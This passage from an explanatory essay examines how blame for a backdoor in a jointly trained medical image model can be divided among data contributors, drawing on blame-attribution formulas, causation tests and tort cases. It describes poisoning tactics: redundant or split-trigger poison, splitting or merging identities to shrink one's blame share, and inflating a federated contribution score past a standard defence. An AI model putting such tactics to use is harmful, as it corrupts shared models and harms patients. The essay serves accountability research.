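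Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, examined such conditions for groups of artificial agents that perform worse together than they could have. Their conditions include efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents that make no difference. They add performance monotonicity, which means that if one agent changes its behaviour while the others keep theirs, and the joint result is no worse, that agent's blame should not rise. They consider this important because a rule without it can discourage agents from acting well.

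They proved that no rule can satisfy all four conditions, and an example with two hospitals shows why. Suppose hospital B poisons its data, hospital A is honest, and B's poison is enough by itself to create the full backdoor. A makes no difference, so its blame is 0. Now suppose A adds the same poison. The backdoor was already at full strength, so the result is unchanged, and performance monotonicity keeps A's blame at 0. Both hospitals have now done the same thing, so symmetry requires B's blame to be 0 as well. But efficiency requires the two to share the blame for the whole backdoor.

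For poisoned data, performance monotonicity seems the obvious condition to give up. It would forbid blaming a contributor for adding redundant poison, which is the case a blame formula most needs to handle. The remove-one test satisfies this condition, which is why the test assigns no blame to any redundant poisoner. The condition makes more sense for agents who are trying to cooperate and need an incentive to improve.

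Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed a compromise called average participation. It takes the improvement each possible group could have made by acting differently, divides it equally among the members who ever make a difference, and averages over all the groups. They compared the rules in a simulation where four agents failed at a task that needed at least $m$ of them to choose a certain action, and varied $m$ from one to four. The hospitals' problem has the same structure if $m$ is the number of hospitals that would have had to leave to remove the backdoor. The table applies their formulas to it.

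| Pattern | Remove-one test | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoor needs all four | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Any three are enough | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Any two are enough | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Any one is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

Each figure is the total blame for all four hospitals, and the backdoor's strength is 1. Only the Shapley value always assigns a total equal to the backdoor's strength. Average participation never assigns too much, but it assigns less blame as the poison becomes more redundant, so four hospitals that could each have planted the backdoor alone would get less than 2% each. Attackers who could add redundant poison would therefore benefit from that rule.

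The researchers also found that when the investigator is uncertain about what the agents did, using a best estimate of their behaviour typically gives an agent more blame than it deserves, and the excess grows with the uncertainty. They therefore propose that an agent should never get more blame than it would if everything were known. They name this condition after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One way to meet it is to assign the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. If noisy retraining put hospital A's share somewhere between 15% and 35%, A would get 15%, and some of the blame would go unassigned.

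### Who counts as one contributor

Any division of blame also depends on a list of contributors. Suppose that the backdoor needs all four hospitals, and that hospital A registers as two, with part of its contribution under each name. There are now five needed contributors, each with a Shapley value of 1/5, so A's total rises from 1/4 to 2/5. The other three fall from 1/4 to 1/5 although they did nothing different. In general, a contributor who appears under $k$ names among $n$ original contributors gets a total of

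$$\frac{k}{n+k-1}$$

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) derives this formula and proves that any rule giving exact Shapley shares to the registered names is open to such manipulation. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) shows similarly that when contributors only ever overlap, one who copies its data and registers twice never loses by it. For example, if any one of the four hospitals is enough to plant the backdoor, and A supplies its poison under two names, A's total again rises to 2/5.

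These works are about payment, where a larger share is a reward. When the share is blame, an attacker wants a smaller one and can get it by merging with another contributor. If the backdoor needs all four hospitals and A and B join the project as one consortium, their combined share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the shares of C and D each rise from 1/4 to 1/3.

Splitting can also lower an attacker's share when the backdoor depends on a threshold. Suppose two contributors supply 200 poisoned documents each and the threshold is 250. Both are needed, so each has a share of 1/2. If one of them instead uses four accounts with 50 documents each, the other contributor and any one of those accounts together reach the threshold. The four accounts then have a combined share of only 1/5, and the other contributor's share rises to 4/5. Whether splitting raises or lowers the attacker's total share can depend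 on the number of new names, as *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) shows for voting.

In the first example, each of A's two accounts has the same share as each honest-looking partner, so an investigator who doesn't know that both accounts belong to A can't tell from the shares that one party was responsible for 2/5 of the total. Degrees of responsibility also depend on the list of contributors. If any one hospital is enough, adding a copy of A lowers every degree from 1/4 to 1/5.

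### Inflating a contribution score

A contributor can also change its score while staying under one name. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* tested this with ten clients in federated learning, mainly using a version of the Shapley value that measures each client's contribution to accuracy. The dishonest client was the one that ranked last when all the clients were honest. It added small batches of synthetic images to its training data, mostly from classes in which it had few or no examples, and chose them so that its updates would look useful and ordinary.

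On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the client's share of the total contribution rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, and its rank rose from tenth to second. The model's accuracy went from 76.75% to 77.59%. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the client moved from last place to between second and seventh.

Accuracy held only roughly in the other tests. It fell in six of the nine, by up to 4.4 points, and rose by as much as 7.1 points in another. The ranks are probably more informative than the sizes of the gains, because the researchers subtracted the lowest client's score from everyone's before calculating the shares, and in eight of the nine tests the dishonest client started at or near zero. Clients that already ranked high gained little or nothing.

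A common defence that discards unusual updates almost never caught the client, doing worse than picking one of the ten at random. The attack also raised the client's score under the remove-one test, though the researchers report only one setup for that test.

More worryingly for blame, a contribution score can rise slightly while the contributor does obvious damage. In one of the comparison attacks, the client gave its data wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, this cut the model's accuracy from 71.6% to 62.5%, but the client's rank improved from tenth to eighth.

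The researchers measured contributions to accuracy, not to a backdoor, and only one client was dishonest at a time. They didn't test whether a poisoner could lower its share of the blame for a backdoor in the same way or shift it to another client. But most of the honest clients' shares fell even though their behavior hadn't changed. If the hospitals divided repair costs by such a formula, one hospital's bill could depend on how cleverly another had chosen its data.

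## Holding several contributors responsible together

The hospitals have to agree on who should help pay a repair bill before they can divide it. Courts and philosophers usually start by asking whether a person's act caused the harm at all, a yes-or-no question. A court can then hold several people responsible for one harm without measuring how much each contributed.

Suppose a woman has a dangerous lesion, and the photograph of it happens to show a small blue mark. The model labels the lesion "harmless", her treatment starts months late, and she sues the hospitals.

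### Three tests of causation

Courts mostly use the but-for test (Robertson, 2009). Under this test, Hospital A caused the backdoor if the model would not have had it without A's data. The remove-one test checks this by retraining the model without A's data.

Under the but-for test, each hospital is a cause if the backdoor needs all four hospitals' contributions, and none is if any one contribution is enough. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the standard example, in which lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match in it, and either would have been enough to burn it down. By this test, neither caused the fire.

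Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, developed an alternative, the NESS test, whose name stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to some set of events that all happened, the set is sufficient for the outcome, and the set without that act is not. In the notation of coalition values, let $N$ be everyone who took part and $\tau$ the strength at which the backdoor counts as present. Contributor $i$ is then a cause if

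$$v(S) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad v(S \setminus \{i\}) < \tau \quad\text{for some } S \subseteq N$$

The but-for (remove-one) test measures a suspect's contribution only within the whole group $N$, and the add-one test measures it only alongside the honest contributors. The NESS test allows any group drawn from those who took part, so it can find causes that the other two miss. If any two hospitals are enough to plant the backdoor, the first two tests give every hospital a score of zero. Under the NESS test, A is a cause because A and B together can plant the backdoor and B alone cannot.

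*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) describes a rescue with the same structure. Three walkers lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger, although any two of them could have done it. No single walker's help was necessary or sufficient, so under the but-for test none of them caused the rescue. Under the NESS test all three did, because each walker belongs to two of the three pairs that could have lifted the trunk.

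Braham and van Hees distinguish the weak version of the test, given above, from a strong version that requires every member of the set to be necessary. The two versions identify the same causes as long as adding a contributor never weakens the backdoor, because one can then remove the unnecessary members of a set and keep the necessary one. They can differ when some honest data weakens the backdoor. A little extra poison that only offset the weakening could count as a cause under the weak version but not under the strong one.

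The third test comes from Halpern and Pearl, who describe a situation by variables, such as whether A poisoned its photographs, and equations for how the variables affect one another. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. The event and the outcome both happened, changing the event would have prevented the outcome in some permitted variation of the situation, and no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions. Versions of the definition differ in which variations they permit.

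The 2001 and 2005 versions let an investigator suppose, within limits, that other people had acted differently. If hospitals B, C and D had stayed honest, the backdoor would have depended on A's poison, so A is a cause even when any one hospital's poison is enough. By the same argument, B, C and D are also causes.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets an investigator hold other variables only at their actual values. If poisoned data from any one of the four hospitals is enough to create the backdoor, changing hospital A's behaviour while the others still poison their data leaves the backdoor in place. No hospital is therefore a cause by itself, but the four together are a single cause, and each hospital is part of it.

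| Pattern among four hospitals | But-for | NESS | Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Halpern–Pearl, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoor needs all four | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Any one is enough | No causes | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | All four together are one cause |
| Any two are enough | No causes | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Every group of three is a cause |

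None of the tests singles out one hospital. The hospitals in these patterns all did the same thing, so any test that treats like cases alike must give the same result for each.

The 2015 definition separates hospitals that are jointly needed from hospitals that are redundant, which Halpern thinks is arguably an advantage. But an investigator should not clear a hospital for being only "part of a cause", because Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a full cause under the earlier two. The degrees of responsibility also carry over. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) assigns 1/2 to each of two events when either alone was enough. The same formula gives each hospital 1/4 when any one of the four is enough, as before.

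### What the tests leave to the investigator

Like the degree of responsibility, a Halpern–Pearl verdict depends on how the events are described. Halpern's 2015 paper adds a variable to the forest fire example for whether the match alone started the fire, but no corresponding variable for the lightning. The lightning is then a cause and the arsonist's match is not even part of one, although the events have not changed. Halpern defends this result by arguing that including such a variable shows what the modeler cares about. But in a dispute between hospitals, each would prefer a description under which it is not part of a cause, so a test that otherwise never singles out one contributor could do so if the choice of variables were biased.

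Halpern treats this as a strength in his earlier paper, because it turns a disagreement about causation into one about which model better describes the world. That is probably right for a court that hears both sides, but it is less reassuring when the investigator works for one of the hospitals.

The weak point of the NESS test is the word "sufficient". In an example Wright discussed, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the poison causes the death only if Pamela is alive when it takes effect. Halpern objects that the test doesn't define sufficiency in a way that requires this condition. Redundant poisoned data that arrives after a backdoor is already in place raises the same problem.

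A formal definition of causation may solve the problem. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) argues that the equations in Halpern and Pearl's approach can express Wright's NESS test, although Wright opposed such attempts.

Lawyers disagree about how far to depart from the but-for test. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called Wright's work the most successful and influential recent work on the subject. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, still argue that the but-for test is inadequate. But the highest court of Massachusetts chose it as the right standard for most cases, including those with several alleged causes (opinion republished by FindLaw).

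### Harm that nobody can divide

The woman's late treatment is a single injury that cannot be divided between hospital A and hospital B. American courts have several ways to handle such harm. The decisions below concern guns and medicines, so they apply to poisoned training data only by analogy.

The simplest rule, in section 27 of the third *Restatement of Torts*, covers redundant causes. The *Restatement* is a summary of American injury law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. When several acts would each have caused the harm alone and at the same time, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm" (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2022). If two hospitals had each planted a working backdoor, neither could avoid responsibility by blaming the other. Sebok, in *Damages*, explains that a later provision deals with payment, and that when both causes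 are wrongful, both parties are liable for all or part of the damages.

The quoted sentence fits some redundant backdoors better than others. If any two hospitals are enough to plant the backdoor, no hospital's act alone would have caused the harm, so the sentence does not clearly apply, although the NESS test would still count every hospital as a cause. The phrase "at the same time" could also be hard to apply in federated learning, where one hospital's poison may arrive many rounds after another's.

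A different problem arises when only one party caused the harm and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (Supreme Court of California, 1948), two men hunting quail with the plaintiff both fired in his direction from 75 yards away, and one pellet hit his eye. The trial court found both men negligent but could not tell whose gun the pellet came from.

Under the but-for test, the injured man would have recovered nothing, because he could not prove his case against either hunter. The Supreme Court of California instead shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can". Neither could, so the court held each liable for the whole damage, whether or not they had acted together, and left them to divide the cost between themselves.

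The hospitals' dispute would resemble this case only on unusual facts. Suppose hospitals A and B both prepared poisoned updates, the server accepted only one, and secure aggregation hid which. Both hospitals did wrong, but only one caused the backdoor. If both updates had gone into the model, the dispute would be closer to section 27, because each would have contributed to the backdoor or could have.

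A proposed final draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005) shifts the burden of proof only if the plaintiff sues all the possible culprits, proves that each of them wrongfully exposed her to a risk, and cannot reasonably be expected to prove which one harmed her. If one of four hospitals was honest, she could not shift the burden to all four. A tracing tool that narrowed the suspects to two hospitals would not help unless other evidence showed that both had done wrong, especially since such tools sometimes flag honest contributors.

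### When the culprits are many

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California had to decide how to handle a case with too many possible culprits to bring to court. Judith Sindell attributed her tumour to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula. Sindell could not identify the maker of her mother's pills, and only five companies were before the court on appeal.

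The judges first rejected the extensions of existing law that she proposed. The rule from the hunting case did not fit, because both hunters had been in court, but the company that made the pills might not be among the five. They also rejected her claim that the companies had acted in concert, which requires that people carry out a common plan or that one knowingly gives substantial help to another's wrongdoing. An unspoken understanding is enough, but the companies had only copied each other's methods, as firms in an industry commonly do.

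Four of the seven judges then created a new rule. If the plaintiff sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each must pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills that caused the injury. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. Sindell's lawyers said that six or seven companies had made 90% of the drug. If so, the court reasoned, there was only about a 10% chance that the company that made the pills would escape liability.

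The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had no part in the plaintiff's injury. The majority's answer depended on there being many victims. A company with 10% of the market might pay a tenth of the damages in cases where its pills did no harm, but across all the cases it would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

Poisoned documents on the open web resemble the drug in some ways. Suppose many people publish interchangeable documents containing the same backdoor, and a developer trains on a sample of them without recording the sources. An investigator might know roughly how many documents each person published but not whose documents entered training. If dozens of developers had trained on samples from the same pool, holding each person liable in proportion to their share of the documents might roughly match the harm they did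 overall. With only one model, errors in assigning liability can't average out across cases.

The analogy also assumes that one contributor's poison can replace another's, which is not true of the pieces of a split trigger or of the two adapters that Ding trained to be harmful only together.

Concert of action is a better fit for backdoors whose trigger is split among contributors. Matching pieces are evidence of a common plan, because strangers would rarely produce pieces that fit together. It would not matter much which piece had the most effect. The opinion in the hunting case repeats an illustration in which two hunters, in one another's presence, each shoot carelessly across a public road. One hits the animal and the other hits a traveller, and both are liable to the traveller. But two hospitals that separately copied the same published attack would look more like the drug companies,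 which had imitated each other without any agreement.

| Rule | What the injured person must show | Closest pooled-training case |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sufficient causes | Each act alone would have caused the harm at the same time | Several hospitals each planted a working backdoor |
| Concert of action | A common plan, or knowing and substantial help | Several hospitals divided one trigger into pieces |
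| Burden shifted to the defendants, as in *Summers* | Every defendant did wrong, one or more caused the harm, and the evidence cannot show which | Two hospitals sent poison and only one update entered the model |
| Market share, as in *Sindell* | The products were identical, nobody can trace the maker, and a substantial share of the makers are in court | Many people published interchangeable poisoned documents |

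### Three contributors

All these rules require both wrongdoing and causation, and a contributor can meet one requirement without the other. Suppose hospital A knowingly planted a piece of a trigger. Hospital D supplied only honest photographs, but the model could not have learned the backdoor without them, just as the models that learned to answer in German needed clean examples. Hospital C also knowingly planted a piece, but the backdoor turned out not to need it.

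C's piece could be unnecessary in two ways. It might have no effect, so the backdoor appears whenever A's and D's data are both present. Or it might be interchangeable with A's piece, so the backdoor needs D's data and a piece from either A or C.

| Hospital | What it did | If C's piece has no effect | If either A's or C's piece is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Planted a piece knowingly | A cause on all three tests | Not a but-for cause, but a cause on the NESS test and the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions |
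| D | Supplied honest data | A cause on all three tests | A cause on all three tests |
| C | Planted a piece knowingly | Not a cause on any test | The same as A |

When C's piece has no effect, the honest hospital, D, is a cause under all three tests and the saboteur C is not. When C's piece is a spare, the result is stranger, because D is the only but-for cause. Under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, D is one cause and A and C together are another.

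D would not be liable in a negligence case, because supplying correctly labelled photographs is not careless. D's data might also count as a condition rather than a cause. Halpern notes that lawyers make this distinction. For example, nobody would normally say that oxygen caused a forest fire, and correctly labelled photographs are likewise a normal part of any training set. But, as with the add-one test, an investigator can treat D's data as background only after learning who was honest.

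If C and A had a common plan, C would be liable along with A for the whole injury, however little its own piece did. If C acted alone and its piece had no effect, it would not have to compensate the woman under the ordinary rule. Robertson quotes a long-standing legal truism that nobody should have to pay for a loss to which their wrong did not contribute. A message between the two hospitals could therefore matter more to C's liability than any amount of retraining.

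Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which averages an agent's responsibility over the situations it thought possible, is another way to judge C. Suppose that before acting, C thought it equally likely that its piece would do nothing, that it would be a spare, and that the backdoor would need it. C's degrees of responsibility in those cases are 0, 1/2 and 1, so its degree of blame is 1/2, although its actual responsibility is 0. Once C learns that the piece did nothing, the same calculation gives 0. Halpern reports that different legal theories have used what a person knew before acting, what they should have known, and what they knew afterwards. Here, that choice determines whether C's degree of blame is 1/2 or 0.

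### Whether blame should follow conduct or effect

Philosophers call the difficulty of holding individuals responsible for what many people did together the problem of many hands. One response is to judge each person only by their own conduct, and the example with a threshold of 250 poisoned documents strongly supports this. Under the but-for test, five contributors who supply 60 documents each are all to blame, but five who supply 70 each are not. Each contributor's guilt would therefore depend on how many documents the others send, which none of them knows.

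Judging conduct also removes a loophole, because attackers who make one another redundant all escape blame under a strict but-for test. The California judges had a similar worry about the two hunters. They quoted an earlier court's reasoning that letting each blame the other would clear both, although both had been negligent and the injury had resulted from that negligence.

Conduct alone, however, does not connect a wrongdoer to a particular victim. Hospital C may deserve punishment, but it is unclear why this woman in particular should collect money from C if C's piece had no effect on the model that misread her photograph. Judging conduct also requires evidence of what a hospital knew, which no test on the model can provide.

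On the other view, blame should follow effects. This view is strongest when someone seeks compensation for a loss. Robertson describes causation as the "linchpin" of the theory that injury law restores a moral balance between the injurer and the injured. Someone who did not contribute to the loss has not upset the balance with that victim, however badly they behaved. Requiring proof of causation also protects the accused. Data from a hospital whose doctors mark lesions with a blue pen resembles an attacker's, but an accuser would have to prove, among other things, that it had an actual effect.

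The loophole for redundant poison does not defeat this view, because a defender can replace the but-for test with the NESS test, on which every redundant poisoner is a cause. Hospital D is a harder case, because its honest data had as much effect as A's poison. The defender has to say that blame follows only the effects of wrongful acts, which matches Robertson's truism. This brings the two views closer together, since both then blame A but not D. They still disagree about hospital C, whose sabotage had no effect.

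They also differ over how much blame each contributor should get. If blame follows effects, a larger effect should presumably bring more blame, which assumes that causation comes in degrees. Braham and van Hees defend this assumption. A contributor either was or wasn't necessary to a particular group sufficient for the outcome, but one contributor can be necessary to more such groups than another, and adding these up gives a degree. Their preferred measure is a generalised form of the Banzhaf index.

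If one contributor supplied 70 poisoned documents, four others supplied 60 each, and the backdoor needs 250, then the largest contributor is necessary to five of the groups that supplied enough documents, and each of the others to three. Dividing responsibility according to these counts gives the largest contributor 5/17, or about 29%, and the others about 18% each. Like the Shapley value, this method does not assign shares in proportion to the poison each contributor supplied.

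Others doubt that it is worth putting numbers on causal contribution. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that many legal theorists would base liability on fault or on the gravity of the harm, because nobody has known how to measure causal contribution. Philosophers have not settled whether it comes in degrees. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that it does.

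The hospitals could apply different views of responsibility to expulsion and repair costs. They could agree to expel any member that knowingly planted poison, whether or not it worked, and to make the members whose poison contributed to a backdoor jointly pay for the repairs. Hospital C would then lose its place but owe nothing for the repairs, unless it had planned the attack with A. Expulsion would require evidence about who altered the photographs and why, while making members pay for repairs would require evidence about how the altered photographs affected the model.
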